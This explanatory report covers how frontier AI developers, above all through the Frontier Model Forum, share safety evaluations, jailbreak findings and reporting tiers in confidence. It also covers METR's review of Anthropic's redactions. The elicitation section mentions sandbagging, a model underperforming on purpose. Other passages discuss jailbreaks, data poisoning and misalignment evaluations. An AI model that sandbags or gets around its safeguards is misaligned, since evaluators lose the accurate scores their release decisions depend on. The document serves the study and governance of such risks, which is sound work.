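# How the Frontier Model Forum and other industry bodies share AI safety evaluation practices in confidence

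## Safety evaluations, and the industry bodies through which developers share them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They run safety evaluations, which are planned tests of whether a model has a dangerous capability, behaves badly, or has safeguards that someone can defeat. Developers publish some of what they learn, pass some to governments, and share some in confidence with competing developers. The best-known channel for this confidential sharing is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023.

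Developers share some safety tests in confidence because publishing a good test can be dangerous. Suppose one developer finds a better way to measure whether a model can coach a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. Its rivals need that test too, because they train models of about the same ability and, with a weaker test, may release one that is more capable than they realise. But a realistic test has to spell out where beginners go wrong and what advice would help them, and an attacker could use the same material as a manual. Nemesys Insights faced a version of this problem after it wrote about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons with a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum manages. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the test set and the papers about it were still awaiting an information hazard review, which checks whether spreading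 true information could cause harm.

### How a safety evaluation works

Developers begin a safety evaluation with a threat model, an account of who might do harm, by what steps, and what stops them now. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, describes how the Forum's members pick a broad area of risk, such as biological weapons, and then work with specialists to write detailed scenarios based on past cases and on what they expect the next models to be able to do. Often the most useful result is finding a bottleneck, a step at which most would-be attackers fail. If the specialists think beginners fail at hands-on laboratory work, quizzing a model on textbook biology is a poor way to measure the danger.

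The tasks follow from the scenario. For the virus case, the non-profit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, also with money from the AI Safety Fund. Its 322 questions, many of which depend on original photographs and microscope images, test whether a model can give practical help when an experiment with a virus goes wrong. A developer can run a fixed question set like this, called a benchmark, quickly and cheaply, but it only partly shows what a model would do for a real person over weeks of work.

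Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Without it, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, refused to answer, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A high score can also mislead, because a model trained on the test questions can do well without the underlying skill. The Frontier Model Forum lists the usual precautions: checking the training data for test questions, separating refusals from failures, running the test several times with different wording, and giving every model in a comparison the same help, such as a few worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. A rival that obtained the question set without this know-how could get a falsely reassuring score.

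The answers then need grading. A computer can mark multiple-choice questions, but open-ended advice on an experiment needs an expert reader. In the most expensive design, testers ask one group of novices to carry out a safe stand-in for the dangerous procedure with the model's help, and another group to do it without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's "uplift".

A small hypothetical trial shows why such results are hard to obtain. With 40 novices in each group, 4 succeed without the model and 10 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 10 to 25 percent, an uplift of 15 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90/40 + 0.25 × 0.75/40), or about 8.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to 31 points. The developer could not tell from these figures whether the model is useless or quadruples a novice's chance of success.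 A larger trial would narrow the range but cost more, and every company that ran its own would have to pay that cost again.

Developers therefore tend to start with evidence that takes less effort to gather, and run more demanding tests only when it doesn't settle the matter. The easiest test is a relative capability assessment, which compares the new model with an older one whose risk they have already judged acceptable. If the new model is broadly weaker than one that was safe without safeguards, they can usually stop. They can also stop if it is about as strong as a model that particular safeguards made safe, provided they will apply those safeguards again. However, a mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. When the comparison doesn't settle the matter, they test for the specific bottleneck skills. If no identifiable bottleneck remains, they simulate a large part of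 the whole attack, as in the trial with novices. The Frontier Model Forum presents this order as a conceptual guide, and in practice developers often run the different kinds of test side by side.

The score matters because the developer has promised to act on it. All six of the Forum's members have published safety frameworks, under names such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some frameworks name the safeguards required once a model reaches the threshold, while others call for a second assessment, with the safeguards switched on, before the developer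 decides whether it can release the model. An evaluation that has too few novices, poor elicitation or a focus on the wrong bottleneck can therefore lead to the wrong decision about filters, access controls, security or delay.

Tests of safeguards are similar, but assessors grade the weaknesses they find. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and jailbreaks vary greatly in severity. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* set out a common scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Assessors score how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it allows, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compared it to CVSS, which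 security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

### Publication, private sharing and reports to government

A developer that has completed this process has threat scenarios, question sets, prompting techniques, scores and working jailbreaks, and it can treat each of these differently. For example, the jailbreak scale is public, and a company can use it to rate a jailbreak that it would never publish.

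Publishing a method reaches the most people, including academics who can check it, small developers who can adopt it, and attackers who can study it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports released between October 2023 and July 2026, many of them on how to test models and where to set thresholds.

Developers who share privately send the information only to those who can use it to fix or test their own models. The Forum's members have done this since March 2025 under a voluntary agreement. However, outsiders cannot easily tell what was shared or whether it helped.

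Developers also share information with governments, by choice or under a legal duty. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that many frontier developers already have voluntary two-way channels with the federal government (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He mentioned in particular the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI. The legal duties come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

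The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief published in May 2026, distinguishes sharing from reporting, which people often treat as the same thing. It also covers incident response, the work of dealing with an incident while it is going on.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
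| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping authorities aware, so that they can oversee safety | Containing the damage and repairing it |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and the parties affected |

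A single jailbreak could involve information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. If a company's testers discover it in a routine evaluation and nobody has misused it, there is no incident, and warning other developers is information sharing. If criminals later use the technique to break into a hospital's network, the company may have to report the incident to an authority, depending on how the law defines an incident. Closing the criminals' accounts and blocking the technique are incident response. A voluntary briefing to a government agency about a new capability still counts as information sharing, because no defined event triggered it.

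Most evaluation results count as sharing under this scheme, since they usually show what a model could do rather than record something it did. The boundary between sharing and reporting is therefore important, and the Forum has an interest in where it falls. The Forum argues in its brief that companies will hold back if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report, so lawmakers should keep the two separate. It also warns that a broad definition of "incident" would overwhelm authorities with reports of little value. Both points are plausible. But the Forum also assigns near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels, and the narrower the legal definition of an incident, the more of that material reaches an authority only when a company chooses to send it.

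### The Frontier Model Forum

The four founders announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2023), they promised a "strong focus initially" on a public library of evaluations and benchmarks, along with secure ways for companies and governments to exchange information about risks. They also planned to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, an aim the Forum has since dropped. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry. The Forum works mainly on severe risks to public safety, above all weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks, so evaluations for bias or bad medical advice fall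 outside its main work.

The Frontier Model Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined, and its membership appears not to have changed since. In testimony in June 2026, Meserole listed the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The jailbreak framework came out in November with supporting statements from executives at five of the six. Meta gave none, but neither Meta nor the Forum has announced a departure. Meserole's list includes neither xAI, which makes the Grok models, nor any Chinese developer, so a warning sent to every member does not reach every frontier developer. The Forum has said that it wants to bring other frontier companies into its sharing arrangement.

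A company that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum chose this definition so that a developer some months behind the leader can qualify; its 2023 definition covered only models that surpassed the best then in existence. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a member must also publish its guidelines for evaluating risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, give evidence that it supports third-party evaluations, and commit to at least three years of financial support.

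The Forum is legally a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues, although it has a policy against lobbying. Member fees fund it. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, far less than its members spend on AI. An operating board of company representatives oversees the executive director, and the board members listed in the annual report mostly hold posts in policy, governance or public affairs. The founders also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance does not mention one. Technical staff take part through workstreams on biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. The biology group has met every two months, with specialists from inside and outside the companies.

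Money for new tests comes largely from a separate fund, the AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023 as a $12 million initiative. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Forum took over the fund's management after the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

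### Other industry bodies

Several other organisations work on related problems, mostly in public. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chat models on how they respond to hazardous requests. The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open, writes guidance on protecting AI systems from attack, which is much more relevant to testing a system's defences than to testing what a model can do. Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, civil society groups and universities, has published model-release guidance that recommends evaluations and says when developers should carry them out. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on the three companies' plan for a self-regulatory body, abbreviated as SAFA.

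## Which parts of an evaluation are kept from the public, and why

Developers keep parts of an evaluation secret for four reasons. An attacker might use the material as a guide. A later model might be trained on the test questions. A competitor might copy a test that was expensive to make, or might learn from the results how to build better models faster. Companies often don't separate these reasons. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

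Confidential exchange between frontier developers protects well against attackers, since few of the people who receive the material are likely to want to misuse it. It also limits what the Frontier Model Forum calls attention hazards, where a publication does harm merely by pointing out a route to misuse that attackers had overlooked. Each company that holds a copy gives thieves another target, but sharing the material among six companies is still much safer than publishing it on the open web.

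The exchange also helps prevent contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so a question posted there may end up in the training data for the next generation of models. Contamination makes a question less useful as a test, whether or not its content is dangerous. However, the members of the exchange train the models themselves, so a test stays useful only if they keep it out of their own training data.

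Trade secrets are a harder case. Suppose a developer has paid virologists for months to write a private test. The developer may agree to share it with rivals, since a contract can restrict how they use it and they may offer their own tests in return. But even with a contract, the rivals save months of work and the developer loses its lead.

The exchange doesn't protect details that would speed up a developer's rivals, because its members are those rivals. An engineer who has read that a training method works can't forget it, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had influenced their company's next model. A developer can instead show such material to an evaluator or a government agency that trains no competing models.

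### What each part is worth to a rival, and what it gives away

Different reasons can apply to different parts of the same evaluation.

| Part of the evaluation | What another developer gains from it | What publication risks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Learns which steps of an attack to test, including ones it had missed | Shows attackers where others fail and what would help them |
| Protocol (the design of the test) | Can repeat the test and compare results | Little for a standard question set; more for a trial that imitates a dangerous procedure |
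| Test items | Can run the same test without paying to write it | Hazardous content, contamination, loss of a costly asset |
| Elicitation method | Avoids a falsely low score | Helps attackers get more out of a model, and may help rivals improve their products |
| Transcripts | Sees whether the model refused, lacked the knowledge or lost marks through bad grading | Exposes the questions together with the model's best answers |
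| Scores | Has a yardstick for its own model and a warning of sudden jumps | May show attackers which model is most useful to them |
| Threshold | Can compare its own limits with those of others | Almost nothing, if stated in general terms |
| Safeguard results | Can check its own safeguards for the same weakness | Gives attackers a working technique until someone fixes the flaw |

Developers can discuss thresholds in public because an attacker gains little from knowing when a company will add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), for example, describes the core biosafety threshold on which the Forum's members and outside specialists were beginning to agree.

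Developers' reasons for withholding their elicitation methods are the hardest to identify. Suppose one developer reports a score of 45 percent from plain prompts, and another reports 60 percent from a model with search tools and ten attempts at each question. Nobody can tell from these figures which model is more dangerous. The second developer would have to explain its set-up, but those details might help an attacker, or a rival whose customers want better answers. The developer therefore has both a security reason and a commercial reason to withhold them, and an outsider can't tell which one decided the matter.

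Transcripts pose a similar but more serious problem because they contain almost everything else in the table. A developer could instead report how many answers were refusals, how many were wrong and how many the graders disagreed about. These counts would give a rival much of what it needs to interpret the score without revealing any dangerous answers.

### The Forum's reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) proposes dividing the information from a biology evaluation among three audiences. As a precaution, it recommends that developers share information more widely only if they are highly confident that doing so won't create an information or attention hazard.

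| Tier | Audience | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, general method, participants' backgrounds, models tested, sample tasks, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks: other developers, government agencies, selected researchers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation techniques |
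| 3 | Those responsible for protecting the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, details of training data, private test sets |

Other developers belong to the middle tier, so by default they don't receive some of the information they could use most, such as a working jailbreak or the private test questions. The Frontier Model Forum allows exceptions. A developer can tell its trusted network that a weakness exists, as long as it doesn't identify the model or the method. It can release the details more widely once it has fixed the flaw, or after a set period, such as twelve months. According to a footnote, developers may sometimes want to share private test sets through a trusted network such as the Forum.

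These exceptions matter because jailbreaks sometimes work on more than one company's models. If a developer warns no one until it has repaired its own model, its rivals may stay exposed without knowing it. A twelve-month delay would be worse, since many of the affected models would be out of date by then.

The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation techniques. Many wanted them to, but the Forum found too little consensus to put the techniques in the public tier. As a compromise, it suggests that a developer might publish the number of hours it spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools, and share the details only with trusted networks.

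The Forum also treats disclosure of eight of its eighteen kinds of information as dependent on the results. Naming the model tested is normally good practice, for example, but not if the test has exposed a weakness that could substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The Forum is similarly cautious with its own work, promising on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page to publish material there only after specialists have reviewed it.

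The tiers are based mostly on hazards, but also on ownership. The Forum would restrict detailed methods if they are "too sensitive" or proprietary, and it cites both misuse and proprietary concerns as reasons to withhold details of training data. When a public report omits one of these details, readers can't tell whether the developer withheld it to prevent misuse or to protect its own investment.

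### One biology evaluation, three readers

In a hypothetical case of how the tiers would work, a developer uses 200 private questions to test whether its model can help a beginner solve practical problems in work with viruses. The model scores higher than the average expert. During the test, the testers also find a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards.

The public report would explain what the test was meant to find out and give its field as virology, or as biology if the narrower term revealed too much. It would describe the method as a set of questions on laboratory troubleshooting. The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy classified biology evaluations by method and field, so these two details would show a reader what kind of test it was. The report would describe the experts, give their average score beside the model's, show one question with the name of the virus removed,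 and state the test's limitations. It would also give the overall level of risk before and after safeguards. A reader could judge whether the approach was sensible but couldn't repeat the test.

Other developers would learn which step of an attack the test concerns, why specialists think beginners fail there, and how each group of questions relates to that step. They would also learn which tools and extra training the testers gave the model, and which kinds of problem it handled well. The model's developer could disclose that one type of safeguard had failed without explaining how. A rival could then build its own test, or run the original if the owner agreed to share the questions.

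A national security agency could receive the questions and answers, the transcripts and the exact technique that defeated the safeguards, if it needed them for a decision. It might also know whether any real group was attempting something similar, which the developer usually can't find out.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts think a developer should be more open when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to be able to check the claim. When a model scores above the threshold for a dangerous ability, the developer might publish little beyond the level of risk. Withholding the details is a reasonable precaution, but it gives the public the least evidence about the most dangerous models. An unusually short report could also alert an attacker that the testers had found something.

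### STREAM, a standard for what readers need

While the Forum started from what is safe to release, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, started from what an outsider needs to judge a test. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies, and in August 2025 published a checklist for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological risks. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with humans or another baseline, and the interpretation of the results.

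Under these criteria, a developer should state which results would show that the model has the dangerous ability and which would rule it out. It should also report how many questions there were, how many times it ran the test, how uncertain the score is, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. The checklist covers only the quality of the report, so a developer that used a poor test and described it fully could still do well.

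STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, and the Forum's tiers both call for a public report to identify the model, include a sample question and describe human performance for comparison. They differ over elicitation, which STREAM says should be described in enough detail for outsiders to understand how the testers got the score. They also differ over real hazards. STREAM recommends that the developer leave the sensitive detail out of the public report, give it to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that party's statement, so that readers know someone outside the company has seen it. The Forum's brief has no such step, although it lists government agencies and third parties among the possible recipients.

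### How much of the silence a hazard explains

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses the checklist to compare three reports published between April and June 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to one evaluation. For each of the 23, the researchers recorded the best performance they found in any of the reports.

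Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by one or more reports, and 8 of these were met fully. No report met the other 7. The best practice was spread across different evaluations, and no single evaluation met all 16. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best evaluation met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

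OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts. The tests were nearly the same, so safety concerns probably don't explain why two of the companies left out confidence intervals.

Because the Gemini report left out expert scores, readers could see that the new model did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models, but not how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores that other researchers had already published. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Keeping these expert scores out of the report can't have protected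 anyone, since they were already public.

The version of the virology test in OpenAI's o3 report was probably too easy to show that o3 had improved on the older o1. It asked the model to pick one correct answer from a list, and both models scored 59 percent. When SecureBio later ran a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which was published only after the o3 report. Still, a rival that relied on the report might have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. A sentence on the limits of the easier format would have warned rivals at no risk to the public.

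Hazard better explains some of the seven criteria that no report met. Reed and colleagues single out sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. Details of elicitation can help attackers, so companies have a case for withholding them. Sample questions can be dangerous too, and caution is understandable for the private set of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report. But about a month before the first of these reports appeared, the Forum, to which all three companies belong, had recommended publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed. One such question would have shown whether Anthropic's test required recalling facts or planning, which readers could not tell from the report, and would have revealed little else to future models. Stating what evidence would prove a conclusion wrong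 usually requires no dangerous biology.

A rough sorting of the whole checklist gives the same impression. Five of the 28 criteria call for something that could plausibly help an attacker: the threat model, the sample question, the grading criteria, the elicitation techniques and the results under alternative conditions. Someone else might classify one or two differently. Most of the rest concern details such as the number of questions, the agreement between graders, or how long staff had to study the results before release. Haste may better explain many of these gaps. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams contributing. A company may also prefer not to say in advance which result would change its mind.

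The comparison has limits. All three of its authors also helped to write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before the standard existed. Scoring the reports required some judgement, although two researchers assessed most of the evaluations separately and the companies had a chance to object. The sample is small and leaves out trials with novices and attempts to break safeguards, where hazards are probably greater. It also makes the industry as a whole look better than it is, because the researchers chose some of the most detailed reports available at the time. Even so, developers could have published much of the missing information without a confidential channel.

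### Evidence that would speed up rivals

More recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and spent part of 2026 comparing what Anthropic knew with what it told the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors may have less and less time to test each one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near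 1.3 or 3 times.

METR could publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also lists in a table, in general terms, what it saw but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, this included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (roughly, how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

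A rival could use such information for purposes other than safety. If it knew which methods had worked and what was slowing Anthropic down, it could move its own researchers and computers to the most promising work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access, which covered measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, and the scores of internal models. Sharing any of this through the Forum would reveal it to Anthropic's main competitors.

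In biology evaluations, a developer can usually separate dangerous information from trade secrets, because a question about a failed virus experiment reveals very little about how to train a better model. But in evaluations of a model's ability to do AI research, the evidence of danger is largely the same data that would help a competitor. If developers come to worry more about AI that automates AI research, more of their safety evidence will be impossible to share with one another.

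Companies have a real reason to keep details from rivals, but it doesn't justify every difference between the private and public versions of an evaluation. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had both. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Disclosing the uncertainty in the estimate would hardly have helped a rival build a better model, and the public needed that information to judge how close Anthropic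 was to its own threshold.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. This suggests that the subject matters, since evidence about whether a model behaves badly is less useful to a competitor than evidence about how to train one. But there was also less to remove, because the three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR had for its study of research.

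Withholding material to avoid speeding up other developers protects Anthropic's commercial position. It may also protect the public, if faster progress everywhere leaves less time for safety work, and Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down in September. Both motives would produce the same redactions, so readers can't infer the motive from what is missing. METR has seen the material and could offer a view, but Bot Mutiny notes METR's concern that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

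Commentators disagree about whether such redactions are acceptable. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer but preferred a redacted report to none, and suggested that Congress ask to see the full version. Some weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had made a more general objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor can check a company in private if there is an agreed standard to check it against. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and that researchers can't develop standards while they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see. This objection is strongest when a developer withholds information to keep it from competitors, because the researchers best placed to test its methods often work for those competitors.

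## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement that lets researchers at competing companies see some of one another's unpublished safety evidence. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what they could exchange and what legal protection they needed. It had also taken the simpler step of briefing members on the main lessons when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats, and had helped to notify people doing similar work at the other companies. This required little trust because both companies had chosen to publish anyway. The agreement also covers findings that a company may never publish.

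In testimony to Congress in June 2026, Meserole called the information-sharing agreement a "side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from the conditions of membership. If so, the Forum could let a company join the exchange without making it a member.

### What members can share

Companies can share three categories of information. *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (text or images built to fool a model) and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). *Threats* are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Companies can share, for example, information about possible attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as offensive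 hacking, acting autonomously, and helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The information must also concern risks specific to frontier AI. A stolen password or an ordinary bug in a company's servers would presumably go through older channels, such as the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) in which firms from one sector exchange security warnings. The Forum chose this narrow scope deliberately. It argues in its May 2026 brief on sharing and reporting that a narrow scope brings together the teams building fixes for these risks and spares them material they can't use.

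The definitions leave some cases uncertain. The category of threats covers attacks on a model but does not mention attacks carried out with a model's help. Suppose criminals use a model to write ransomware. If they tricked it into ignoring its safeguards, the trick counts as a vulnerability. If the model helped because no safeguard applied, the case qualifies only if it reveals a capability of concern, and a member could reasonably decide either way on whether it does.

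Results of safety evaluations fit most naturally under capabilities of concern. A developer whose new model can break into a well-defended network could tell its rivals, who could then check their own models for the same ability. Test methods have no category of their own. A developer could probably share a question set or an elicitation technique as information about a capability, but the Forum's examples all concern findings rather than methods.

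The wording on vulnerabilities has become more specific since the announcement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* listed "information and artifacts related to jailbreaks" among the things members may share, so a member can pass on a working prompt as well as a warning that one exists. This goes further than the Forum's reporting tiers for biology evaluations, which by default keep such details from other developers. A member that followed the tiers strictly would withhold the biology jailbreaks that still work, which are the ones its rivals most need to test.

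### Who sends it, and how it reaches the others

The agreement is voluntary, so each member decides whether to share the information it holds. A member that withholds a finding breaks no rule that the Forum has described. If no member reports a serious jailbreak in a given month, the others therefore can't conclude that nobody found one.

Outside researchers find jailbreaks too, but they can share them with the exchange only through a member company. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes how unevenly companies treat such reports. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many frontier developers before release, yet companies dispute the severity of even his reports, set the timetable alone, and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. If the company that receives a report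 dismisses it, the other five members may never hear of it.

The Forum says it has built legal and technical infrastructure to keep the exchange secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but it has not explained how this works. How the information is stored and whether senders can choose their recipients would matter a good deal to a company deciding what to send. If the Forum keeps everything in a shared library, a single break-in could expose every jailbreak in it, whereas messages sent directly between companies would expose fewer. A company that could send a finding to only two trusted rivals might share more, but the other three would have less information than they thought.

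The Forum calls the arrangement a pilot, and only member companies receive the information. The agreement gives governments no access, although a member can brief an agency separately. In slides for a May 2026 workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards agency, the Forum said that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

A recipient of many jailbreaks also has to decide which to fix first, and the Forum's jailbreak rating framework should help. Its four categories closely match those in a draft that Anthropic developed with partners in Project Glasswing, its software security programme, and published in mid-2026. Assessors using Anthropic's draft add up the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. They can raise the result if the formula understates the danger,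 but they can't lower it.

One of Anthropic's examples concerns Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today would score zero because every scanner already detects it. An assessor therefore needs to know what other tools and models can do, and developers that tell one another about new capabilities can judge this better than outsiders can. The rating also covers discoverability. A technique scores zero on this measure if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the full score if it is public. A leak from the exchange could therefore make a jailbreak more severe even if the technique stayed the same.

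### What a recipient may do with it

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published the only nine purposes for which a member may use information it receives.

| Permitted use | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improving systems that detect threats; building profiles of attackers and lists of the traces they leave |
| Safe development of models | Changing how a model is developed to make it safer, including generating artificial training data to close known safety gaps |
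| Incident response | Preparing countermeasures and procedures for particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Improving safety and security tests, including automated benchmarks and red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) |
| Safeguards | Strengthening defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advancing safety research and enabling independent evaluations of capability and safety |
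| Safety guidance development | Informing internal policies, governance and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Improving systems that spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and repairing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

The entry on model evaluations matters most for testing. Suppose one developer tells the others that its model failed to break into a simulated company network when given plain prompts, but succeeded with a command line, a notebook for its plans and twenty attempts. A rival can repeat its own hacking tests with the same set-up, since its earlier scores may have been too low, and can give the set-up to its red team. But it cannot build the set-up into the coding assistant it sells, even though the notebook and repeated attempts would probably improve the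 product, because the Forum limits the use of such information to "identifying and mitigating safety- and security-relevant risks".

The entry on safety research is the loosest of the nine. Most frontier developers count work on making a model follow instructions more reliably as safety research, but that work also makes the model easier to sell. Research is usually published, and the list doesn't specify whether a scientist may publish a result that draws on a rival's confidential finding. It is also unclear how members can "enable independent capability and safety evaluations" with information that only members may receive. A developer could use what it has learned to give an outside evaluator better access or advice without passing on the original material, but a cautious company lawyer would probably allow no more than that.

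Two of the permitted uses, testing and training, can conflict. A developer that receives 300 dangerous biology questions could test its model on them, or it could generate thousands of similar questions and train the model to refuse them. After that training, the model may score well on the original 300 because it has learned to recognise that kind of question, but still give a dangerous answer to a slightly different request. The rules allow both uses, so the sender would have to ask recipients to keep test questions out of training.

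The limit to safety purposes also bars a company from telling a customer that a rival's model has an unrepaired flaw, or using a rival's scores to decide which abilities to train next. The first breach might come to light if the customer mentioned it, but the second would leave almost no trace outside the company.

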